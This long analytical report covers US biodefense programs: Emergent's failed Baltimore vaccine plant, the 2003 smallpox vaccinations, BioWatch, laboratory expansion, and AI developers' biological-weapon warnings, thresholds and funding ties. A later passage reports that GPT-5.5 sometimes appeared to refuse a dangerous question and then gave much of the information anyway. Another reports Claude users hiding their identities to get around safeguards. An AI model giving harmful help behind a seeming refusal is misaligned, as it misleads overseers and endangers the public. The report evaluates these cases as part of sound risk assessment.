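Fauci defended biodefense research by arguing that the knowledge, laboratories and trained people it paid for would also help against new natural diseases, because the body fights a germ the same way whether a terrorist or an animal passed it on. By 2011, the Combating Terrorism Center credited the program with advances in understanding how the immune system responds to viruses used to carry material into cells. It also listed the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus as a benefit, although opponents of risky research consider that work a danger.

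Covid-19 tested Fauci's argument on a much larger scale. BARDA, the health department's agency for developing countermeasures, is the clearest success. In 2020 it had staff who knew how to contract with drug companies for products that did not yet exist. With emergency money from Congress, it committed almost $1 billion to developing Moderna's vaccine and backed several others.

The research behind the vaccines is a weaker example. While studying MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease, NIAID scientists and university colleagues learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best provokes immunity. Moderna and Pfizer both used the method. But NIH had founded the NIAID laboratory to look for an AIDS vaccine, and the method came partly from research on a common childhood lung infection. That history supports spending on virology in general more than on biodefense.

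The antiviral drug remdesivir had closer ties to biodefense. Army and CDC scientists had helped its maker test it against Ebola, and NIAID had paid university researchers to try it on coronaviruses. In NIAID's trial of 1,062 hospital patients with Covid-19, those given the drug recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 for the rest. A larger World Health Organization trial found little or no effect on deaths.

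The stockpile was short of simpler supplies. It had handed out most of its protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In March 2020 it held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Masks would have been useful against almost any airborne disease, including many that an attacker might choose, but no mask supplier was as determined as Emergent.

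Leitenberg objected that the government could buy such spin-offs directly for much less. The vaccine research largely supports him, since much of it came from programs aimed at natural diseases. His objection is less convincing for BARDA, because Congress created the agency largely out of fear of an attack and might not have funded one like it for natural disease alone.

### Emergent's Baltimore plant

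The government had also tried to buy manufacturing capacity in advance. In 2012 the health department signed a contract with Emergent to have the Bayview plant in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in an emergency. In May 2020 it awarded the company $628 million to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccines there.

*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a joint staff report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and the House oversight committee, describes the results.

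| What happened to the doses | Millions |
|---|---|
| Destroyed because of poor quality control, late 2020 and early 2021 | about 240 |
| Expired in quarantine | 60 |
| Made after production restarted in July 2021, then destroyed | 90 |
| Total lost | about 390 |
| Still held for testing in May 2022 | 135 |
| Made before the 2021 shutdown and released by regulators | more than 180 |

Of the doses made before the shutdown, Emergent lost about two for every one that regulators released. Sixty million doses, not necessarily defective, expired in quarantine because the company had contaminated other batches by mixing up the two vaccines. Emergent received $330 million before the government ended the contract in November 2021, and ending it saved a further $320 million. The health department did not ask for its money back because some of the doses had been usable.

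Officials had plenty of warning about the Bayview plant. On April 1, 2020, BARDA reviewers reported a "failure of quality systems" there, and regulators who inspected it that month found that workers lacked training for their jobs. The department awarded the contract anyway. In November AstraZeneca sent teams to the plant to deal with bacterial contamination and concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. Johnson & Johnson went ahead that month despite its compliance director's concerns.

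Emergent's managers also knew about the plant's quality problems. In June 2020 Sean Kirk, who oversaw manufacturing, privately agreed that the quality department had room to improve and called that "a huge understatement." A month later he told AstraZeneca that Emergent was "confident" in the plant's basic quality systems. Just before an inspection in February 2021, employees removed tags that marked batches with possible problems. An outside consultant wrote that they did it "to avoid drawing attention."

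The investigators worked for two Democratic committee chairs and were examining a Trump administration contract, so they had a political reason to be harsh. But their strongest evidence comes from the company's own emails and from inspections done before the award. Kirk's messages also document private doubts, which critics of the bioterrorism warnings could rarely do, though his doubts were about a factory rather than the threat.

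Bayview shows the limits of paying for idle capacity. A contract can reserve a building without securing experienced workers. Emergent acknowledged in the summer of 2020 that most of its temporary workers had little or no experience in making medicines. The plant was short of the tacit knowledge that terrorists had also struggled to acquire.

### The smallpox vaccinations of 2003

Giving healthy people the smallpox vaccine carried risks that storing it did not. In December 2002, as the government prepared for war with Iraq, President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers, followed by up to 10 million more health workers, police officers and firefighters. The program used the old vaccine, which contains a live virus and has more side effects than the one doctors later gave for mpox.

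By the end of October 2003, 37,901 civilians had volunteered, less than 8 percent of the first target. Many hospitals and workers doubted that the threat justified the risk, and Congress did not set up compensation for people injured by the vaccine until April, three months after the program began. The armed forces, which could order people to take part, had vaccinated about 450,000 by the middle of the year.

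By the end of October health officials had received 822 reports of adverse events among the civilian volunteers, 100 of them serious. Three people died. Doctors also found 21 probable or suspected cases of inflammation of the heart or its lining, a side effect they had not expected to be so common. The vaccine probably caused most of the inflammation, but nobody has established that it caused the deaths, some of which were from heart attacks in people with other risk factors.

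Critics such as Cohen, Gould and Sidel had good grounds for calling the smallpox vaccination campaign a failure, because it harmed people and fell far short even of its own target. American searchers found no smallpox in Iraq, and the campaign lost momentum within months. Defenders could say that a core of vaccinated staff would have been invaluable in an outbreak, which was a reasonable case for vaccinating a small number of volunteers. But exaggerating a threat does more harm when officials respond by treating healthy people than when they stockpile supplies.

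### BioWatch

In 2003 the government also began placing air samplers in large cities to detect a germ attack before anyone fell ill. The system, BioWatch, covered more than 30 cities by 2015 and cost nearly $87 million a year. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, so results come 12 to 36 hours after a release. Results could still be useful by then, since symptoms can take days to appear.

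Nobody has shown that BioWatch would work. Homeland Security officials said it could detect an attack big enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that they had never specified how sensitive the system had to be to detect one. The department could not release dangerous germs in a city, so it tested the system with substitutes and in sealed chambers. It also had computer simulations, but none combined the test results with a full assessment of whether the system met its goal.

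BioWatch produced 149 mistaken detections from 2003 to 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Most involved the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever, and scientists familiar with the system thought harmless relatives of it had set off the tests. Homeland Security officials objected to the term "false positives" because the samplers had detected something real in the air, but CDC scientists used it for all 149. The CDC scientists' usage is right for practical purposes, because a mayor needs to know whether there has been an attack.

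With so many false alarms, even a perfect detector of real attacks would be hard to trust. BioWatch averaged 12.4 of them a year. If a real attack came once every 40 years and BioWatch never missed one, the chance that any given alert was real would be:

0.025 ÷ (12.4 + 0.025) ≈ 0.2%

If an attack came once in 40 years, about one alert in 500 would be real. Local health officials disregarded every false alert, sometimes after hours of tense discussion, and they would no doubt be tempted to disregard a real one. Homeland Security has since adjusted the system to reduce false alarms, which would raise the share of alerts that are real, though that share would be lower if attacks were rarer than assumed.

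The department tried three times to improve or replace BioWatch. The first attempt was an automatic version meant to give results in under six hours. The department canceled it in April 2014, after tests ran into problems and its advantages were judged not to justify the cost. It dropped a second project in 2018 as neither technically feasible nor affordable, and a third in March 2024 because the technology was not ready. GAO had recommended in 2015 that the department establish what BioWatch could do before upgrading it, and later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

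*Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) quotes a New York Times article that attributed the canceled upgrades to a lack of funding. GAO puts more weight on technology that did not work well enough for its price. Mauroni himself blames both Congress and the department, which he says could not properly test what companies offered. He says BioWatch has survived because nobody wanted to close it and then be blamed if an attack followed.

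A supporter of the Homeland Security office that ran BioWatch wrote in The Hill that the program indirectly benefited Seattle because its committees were the only place where the city's public health and public safety leaders met regularly. He credits that group with being the first to detect Covid-19 in the United States. The meetings may well have helped, but the city could have held them without BioWatch's air samplers.

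BioWatch was still running in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security offered new grants for the program through its *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*. HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, lists the tasks, which still include retrieving samples and transporting them to a laboratory.

### More laboratories and more insiders

Studying dangerous germs requires secure laboratories and people with permission to use them. Level 4 laboratories, the most secure, handle diseases with little or no treatment, such as Ebola. Level 3 laboratories handle germs such as those that cause anthrax and plague. The level 4 figures come from testimony by GAO's chief technologist, Keith Rhodes, and the level 3 figures come from later GAO reports. The last row is an estimate by Gigi Kwik Gronvall of O'Toole's Center for Biosecurity, which had no obvious reason to make the program look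 risky.

| | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 laboratories, working or planned | 5 (2001) | 15 (2007) | 3 times |
| Level 3 laboratories registered to hold listed agents | 415 (2004) | 1,495 (2010) | 3.6 times |
| People with access to listed agents | about 700 (2001) | over 14,000 (2008) | 20 times |

Other counts of level 3 laboratories for around 2011 range from 200 to more than 1,400, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, because some people count every laboratory and others count each institution once. The center puts the number before the anthrax letters at about 20, so even the lowest later count is a tenfold increase.

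By April 2004, NIH had announced plans for 20 times as much biosafety level 4 laboratory space as it already had, according to Scientific American. John La Montagne, NIAID's deputy director, said that without a proper assessment he could not tell whether the country needed "six times more, 12 times more or 100 times more." Rhodes told Congress in 2007 that "we are at greater risk today" of an epidemic because there were many more laboratories and little oversight of them. Ebright added that rapid hiring lowers the average experience of laboratory staff.

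The known effects of laboratory accidents were small. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of possible losses or releases of listed agents. Eleven workers caught infections, but none died, and none is known to have infected anyone else. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax that it believed was dead. GAO counted 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a dangerous germ before treating it as safe, and said the true number was unknown.

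This record does not rule out a serious accident. A laboratory epidemic could be both rare and disastrous, so the calculation about 25 quiet years applies here too. Supporters of biodefense who deny that the absence of attacks proves safety cannot consistently cite the absence of epidemics as proof that the laboratories are safe.

The risk from insiders grew with the number of people who had access to dangerous germs. If each newcomer was as likely to misuse a germ as the scientists who already had access, a twentyfold increase in people raised the risk twentyfold. Screening would have to remove 95 percent of that risk just to bring the total back to its original level. Ebright said in 2008 that every one of the roughly 15,000 people with access was a possible source of another attack like the one in 2001. That figure counts everyone who had the opportunity, though, and very few scientists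 want to kill anyone. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the only insider on record to carry out such an attack was a veteran of the small program that existed before the expansion.

The usual reply is that better screening and supervision can limit the danger. Screening could certainly have been better, since the Army relied partly on its scientists to report their own mental health problems. A review panel concluded in 2011 that Ivins had a long history of diagnosable mental illness before he was hired in 1980. C. J. Peters, a virologist who had known him, doubted that psychological screening would have caught him, because most colleagues thought he was merely odd. Peters and those who favor better screening may both be right, since a check of medical records could have found what an interview missed.

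Other safeguards, such as video surveillance and a rule that nobody works alone, do not depend on judging a person's character. They would have made Ivins's late nights in the laboratory much harder to explain. Since 2012 federal rules have also required institutions to assess, and keep monitoring, people who work with the most dangerous agents. In 2011 Cole called claims that the expansion had made the country less safe overall "overwrought" and thought that new security measures had helped. But the year before, the commission led by Graham and Talent, which wanted more biodefense, had given the government a D+ for laboratory oversight. Cole's judgment is plausible for accidents. The evidence on deliberate misuse is too thin to support either side, though the government itself concluded that the only fatal case came from an insider.

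### Budgets and policy in 2026

The Trump administration has tried to cut much of this spending, and Congress has mostly refused. Its fiscal 2026 proposal would have cut BARDA's funding by $361 million, or about 36 percent, and BioShield's by $100 million. Congress instead increased both slightly. But in August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had already canceled almost $500 million of BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna and Pfizer made for Covid-19, arguing that these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. Many scientists replied that no other vaccines could be adapted so quickly to a new disease. The canceled projects had an obvious use against natural outbreaks, while the armed forces kept ordering anthrax vaccine.

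The Department of Homeland Security's spending law for fiscal 2026, enacted in April, broke up its Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The office's staff had already fallen from 200 to 137 in the six months to March. The law moved an $84 million "Biological Support Program" to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The program is probably BioWatch, since the amount is close to what BioWatch cost in 2015. A few weeks earlier, the administration had proposed moving the office's programs to the department's cybersecurity agency instead, and AFCEA, an association for the defense technology industry, reported that the plan included money for BioWatch.

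In September 2026, officials from the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate promised "large investments" in detecting biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). They want new test sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle, and closer partnerships with industry. Samuel Howerton, the department's chief scientist for this work, said he often thinks about germs escaping through malice or a scientist's stupidity. FedScoop cites artificial intelligence as one reason the threats are changing, and in May the department asked companies how it could also help detect them.

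## Who warns about AI and biological weapons, and what they stand to gain

Emergent sold a vaccine against anthrax, whereas the companies that build the most capable AI models warn about their own products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish some of the most detailed warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons. Both companies also put money into defenses. They therefore have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down.

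### What the developers have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might supply the missing knowledge for large biological attacks. In May 2025 his company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used on any earlier model. Anthropic sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The relevant one concerned help for people with a basic scientific education who want chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but it applied them anyway, partly to test and improve them before they became necessary.

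OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, 2025, when it released an AI agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but reasoned that its previous models had been close to that level and that several small improvements might together have crossed it. OpenAI classified GPT-5 the same way that August, with the same caveat.

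By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

In its September 1, 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It thought the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty" and still restricted the model's help with risky biology research. It had reached the same conclusion about Opus 5 in July.

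Anthropic was less consistent about CB-1. In the summary of the September document, it judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it called the question difficult to answer with full confidence and said it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. Danzig had put a similar qualification in an endnote.

The qualifications also tend to disappear as a warning spreads. Fortune (2025) reported that the "High" label meant OpenAI's agent can give novices "meaningful assistance", which is more than OpenAI said it knew. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, spoke more vividly in an interview than the company did in its announcement. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, he said someone could try to make a virus like the one that causes Covid, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible."

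Anthropic writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests itself and decides whether a model has passed. By late May 2026 it had also reworded its CB-2 threshold, which it called a clarification. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists.

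Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it did not meet the CB-2 threshold. That description seems much closer to the old threshold than to the new one. The rewording may have mattered little in practice, because Anthropic restricted the model's biology help anyway, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the model would have met the original threshold.

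MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the CB-2 decision depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with human testers. The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment had also relied on expert judgment, but its experts had few real terrorist programs to study, while Anthropic's had a model they could examine.

### Money for defenses

OpenAI has invested in at least two companies that sell protection against the danger it describes. *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding* (2025) reported the first, in a New York company developing software to detect biological attacks and update countermeasures. The second was in Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to design antibody drugs. The table lists both investments and two later commitments.

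| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Valthos | $30 million | OpenAI, Founders Fund, Lux Capital |
| November 2025 | Red Queen Bio | $15 million | OpenAI as lead investor, with three others |
| 2026 | SecureBio's disease detection work | $17.2 million | OpenAI Foundation |
| 2026 | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | up to £200 million | OpenAI and Anthropic |

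Some of OpenAI's leaders also had a personal stake in Red Queen Bio. Seetharaman (2025) reported for Reuters in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board member, Nicole Seligman, had earlier invested in Helix Nano, the drug company that Red Queen Bio came out of. Both would receive shares in the new company as part of the deal. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had an indirect stake that OpenAI valued at less than $2,500. Reuters gave no value for Altman's or Seligman's stake.

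A spokesperson said these executives took no part in approving the investment, and that OpenAI's chief compliance officer and the board members without a conflict had reviewed and approved it. This was better than Danzig's practice, because OpenAI acknowledged the holdings when it announced the deal and kept the executives out of the decision.

Someone who stays out of a decision can still press for the deal beforehand. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of another company, the fusion startup Helion, in which Altman holds much of his wealth. He had no formal part in OpenAI's decision about Helion, but he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million, and his efforts made some employees uneasy. OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest rules after briefly firing him in 2023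 but has never published the details. There is no known report that he pushed for the Red Queen Bio investment.

Altman's outside holdings matter more than most executives' would. According to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, he owns no direct share of OpenAI but has investments in hundreds of startups. A deal between OpenAI and one of them could therefore make him richer even if it didn't benefit OpenAI.

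For OpenAI itself the sums are tiny. The company was planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation of around $850 billion in April 2026. Even if it had supplied the whole Red Queen Bio round, the investment would have been:

$15 million ÷ $850 billion ≈ 0.002%

OpenAI seems unlikely to call its own product dangerous just to raise the value of such a small holding. The startups depend far more on the warnings. According to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026), Red Queen Bio says its mission is to build biological defenses faster than AI's capabilities grow, and it had raised $36 million by September 2026. But its first drugs are for bird flu and other influenza viruses, with trials planned for 2027. They could be useful even if nobody ever misuses AI, whereas an anthrax antitoxin had little use without an attack.

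Helix Nano helped OpenAI create tests of biological risk before some of its people started Red Queen Bio, a company meant to counter that risk. Hannu Rajaniemi, a co-founder of Red Queen Bio, said they had seen AI's biological abilities advance faster than they expected and felt they needed to start building defenses. His explanation is plausible, but he also has a commercial reason to give it. Other laboratories can check the tests regardless of his motive.

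### AI as a biodefense product

OpenAI also offers its own models for biodefense. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, and in May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved institutions access for work on drugs, detection and planning. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan OpenAI published that June, asks governments to choose priority threats, pay for places to test AI-supported work and modernize their purchasing.

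Human Genome Sciences had also sought a government commitment for its anthrax drug, raxi, but OpenAI depends much less on such a commitment. The government was the only customer for raxi, while OpenAI's Rosalind is also meant for ordinary drug research. In October 2026 OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose platform helps drug companies coordinate their work, to combine it with Rosalind. Biodefense may turn out to be a minor part of that business.

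The plan also supports better masks, cleaner indoor air and more manufacturing capacity, none of which OpenAI sells, and OpenAI acknowledged that biodefense is not "a technology problem alone." A rich company could do some good by arguing for masks, which had no supplier as determined as Emergent, though one line in a plan is much weaker advocacy than Emergent's 52 lobbyists provided.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, started a biosecurity program in July 2026. It will also work with Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The British government is putting in £100 million, so OpenAI and Anthropic could pay two-thirds of the combined £300 million. One of the lab's two tasks is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. If the companies pay that much, the lab will need firm protection for staff who conclude that the companies'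 models are unsafe or that the companies have exaggerated the danger.

### Testers, foundations and a commission

SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests AI models for OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and also receives money from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's $17.2 million is for a division separate from the one that tests models, which looks for new diseases by reading the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost the same board members.

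An evaluator in this position might go easy on OpenAI in the hope of another grant. SecureBio says the grant gives neither OpenAI nor the foundation control over what it publishes. Its two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and it has published its conflict-of-interest policy. The best evidence in its favor is an assessment of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio's testers published in April 2026, when the grant was still undecided. They reported that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave much of the information anyway.

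That is one good test of SecureBio's independence, and everyone involved knew the stakes at the time. People at SecureBio worry more that they will gradually become more generous without anyone asking them to. They also point out that developers usually pay for the evaluations of their own models, which is a closer tie than the grant. They also worry that OpenAI could use the grant as political cover, citing its spending on detection when critics ask for costlier safeguards.

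Because few groups test AI models for biological risk, agreement between companies is weaker evidence. SecureBio and Signature Science, a national security contractor, worked on biological evaluations for OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. If both companies conclude that their models are near a dangerous level, they may be repeating the opinions of the same few specialists.

A large donor can cause the same problem. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has for years paid for research and advocacy on both dangerous AI and pandemics. It has no vaccine or software to sell, but it would find it awkward to conclude that a danger it had spent heavily on was small. Like the officials at Danzig's seminars, ten groups with the same donor do not provide ten independent opinions.

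The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has listed among its supporters Open Philanthropy and Bavarian Nordic, which makes the smallpox vaccine in the American stockpile. Tom Ridge, who issued the 2004 threat determination for anthrax as Secretary of Homeland Security, was one of its first chairmen, and Tom Daschle has been a member. In a recent report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the commission claimed that AI "can already design novel biological threats."

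Bavarian Nordic profits if governments keep fearing smallpox, but this report was about tracing the source of an attack, which would not increase vaccine sales. The claim about AI still needs checking because it seems to go further than AI developers' own claims. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 weak at original ideas. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used AI to design 16 working viruses, but those infect bacteria and are very far from a threat to people.

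### The charge of strategic alarm

Critics have accused AI developers of using fear to shape the law. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was frightening people to win regulation that suited it. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using doubtful studies to have open models regulated out of existence. He was responding to a report on hacking, but the charge applies equally to warnings about biology.

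An open model is one that its developer releases for anyone to download and run. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models on computers they control, where they can watch for dangerous questions, block the answers and ban users. The developer of an open model can do little of this after releasing it, because users can remove the safeguards. A law requiring constant monitoring would therefore cost Anthropic almost nothing extra but might make some open models illegal.

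The commercial advantage is real, but it would exist whether or not the models were dangerous. Emergent also stood to gain when it warned that VaxGen could not deliver, and it was right. If an open model could help a novice make a weapon, the main reason to worry would be that no one could recall it. The critics had interests too. Meta was giving away its leading models when LeCun made the charge, and Sacks had been a technology investor.

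A related complaint is that warnings work as advertising. A company that says its model might help someone make a weapon is also saying that the model is extremely capable, which may please investors. The usual reply is that no business gains by calling its product dangerous, because doing so drives away customers and attracts regulation.

The invented numbers from the earlier discussion of interested experts can be extended to show how much. The listener again starts at 50 percent. Now add a company that loses sales by warning, and so does it only 40 percent of the time when the danger is serious and 5 percent when it is not. If that company warns, the chance that the danger is serious is:

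0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89%

If it gives no warning, the chance is:

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

| Speaker | Chance of serious danger after a warning | Chance after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% |
| Company that gains from alarm | 55% | 9% |
| Company that loses sales by warning | 89% | 39% |

A listener should be wary of whichever is good for business, warnings or reassurance, and take the other very seriously.

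The evidence on the cost is mixed. Anthropic expected its 2025 safeguards to block some legitimate questions and moderately raise its computing costs. Its 2026 restrictions also keep ordinary customers from using its best model for some kinds of biology. But vetted scientists can apply for fewer restrictions, and OpenAI has built Rosalind for such scientists, so the companies may recover some of the lost business. Neither company has published what its safeguards cost in sales.

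On balance, the decisions to apply safeguards look more like serious warnings than advertising, because the companies had to build the safeguards and operate under them. Interviews and essays about the danger require much less of a company. When a company concludes that its model has not crossed the CB-2 threshold, it is offering reassurance about a product it wants to sell, so that conclusion deserves more outside checking than the warnings do.

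Defenders also say that somebody has to pay for defenses, and that the developers are an obvious choice because they are adding to the risk. Kwon told Reuters that more technology was one of the best ways to reduce that risk. A critic could fairly answer that a company can also reduce it by releasing the technology more slowly. OpenAI could do both, but only slower releases would cost it much.

### OpenAI's classification and Anthropic's five cases

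The five tests applied to Alibek, Danzig and Emergent can also be applied to each of these companies' warnings. OpenAI's classification of its agent in July 2025 does fairly well. It came three months before the Valthos investment and ten months before Rosalind Biodefense, although Altman and Seligman may already have owned their shares in Helix Nano. OpenAI stayed within its evidence by saying it had no proof, and everyone knew it was judging its own product.

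SecureBio's testers partly supported OpenAI. They found the agent no better than an earlier model at many tasks, but more useful where it had to find and combine many sources. SecureBio had some ties to OpenAI, since staff from both had begun talking that May about working together on pandemic defenses. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. That praise supports the precaution but adds no evidence that the agent was dangerous. The label also burdened OpenAI by requiring it to add safeguards.

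In a warning on September 10, 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company said it had blocked them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

The timing of this warning counts less in its favor, because Anthropic already had a reputation for caution to maintain and a product to sell. Any reader could see this interest. Anthropic chose the words "could support" because it did not know what the scientists intended. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the report whether the work had any link to a state weapons program. To judge that, he would want to know about the scientists' earlier publications, institutions and funders.

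It is harder to assess what Anthropic stood to lose by publishing its report. The company admitted that people had used its product for alarming work, which invites lawsuits and regulation. But the report also advertised the company's ability to catch them, which the maker of an open model lacks. Gounder, a physician, pointed out instead that no law required Anthropic to do the blocking.

### Opinions from outside the companies

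Scientists disagreed about the five cases, partly along professional lines. In *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay on the reaction, Wain-Hobson reports that people from security and public health tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down. Kristian Andersen, a virologist, considered the work basic research. One academic feared that companies like Anthropic could decide which research was too dangerous and "just shut it down." This fear is reasonable, but virologists also have an interest in avoiding restrictions on their field.

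Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, said the cases were not evidence of an imminent attack, but he was still very worried because AI was speeding up advanced biology while public trust in health agencies was falling. He helped found SecureBio, so he has a stake on the other side. Wain-Hobson has no obvious financial stake, but he has campaigned for years against risky virus research and was inclined to believe the worst about it. He wrote that in all five cases the users had tried to hide who they were and get around the safeguards, which is odd behavior for people doing ordinary science. The academics he criticized had overlooked this.

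Biodefense scholars such as Koblentz generally gain when people worry about biological weapons, so it is useful that he declined to draw the alarming conclusion. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article published by MIT Technology Review in September 2026, reports that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are sufficient.

Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, may be the nearest thing to a disinterested expert. He had seen no example from Anthropic that a scientist could not have managed without AI. But he thought that AI increased the risk of misuse by putting the methods within reach of more people. These views are consistent, since AI may help beginners even if it teaches experts nothing.

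## What tests of AI biological help show, and how far the comparison holds

Eloit suspected that AI helps beginners, and researchers can test this by experiment. They use the term "biological uplift" for the added ability to cause biological harm that a person gains from a tool such as an AI model. To measure it, they give one group AI and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare what the two groups can do.

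A test of AI help means little without a second group that does the same task without AI. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe a 2023 exercise at MIT in which undergraduates asked chatbots how to obtain a dangerous virus. The alarming answers helped bring the subject to governments' attention. But nobody had tried the same task with only a search engine, so nobody could tell how much AI had helped the students.

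### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, into two groups. For eight weeks, participants worked alone for four hours a day on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They had equipment and supplies but no instructions. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

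The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Other results favored the AI group. It had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, although the differences could have been due to chance. In one task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. Among people who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider and statistically significant. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who reach a late step must already have passed the earlier ones.

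Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

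Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers; Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological catastrophes; and the Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. But the funders had little room to influence the result, because the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

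### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubled the success rate, each had about two chances in three of coming from the AI group. There are 126 ways to pick four people out of nine, so the chance of getting exactly four from the AI group was:

No difference: 126 × (1/2)^9 ≈ 25%

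Success rate doubled: 126 × (2/3)^4 × (1/3)^5 ≈ 10%

The researchers had planned for far more successes. They calculated that, with so few, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result favors no difference over a doubling by about 2.4 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should still give doubling about a 29 percent chance, and the AI group's better record on individual tasks would raise that figure.

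The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95 percent interval for the change in the completion rate, from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The upper limit can be compared with a threshold that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, had proposed in his 2025 report for GovAI, an AI policy institute. He estimated that if AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, equivalent to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

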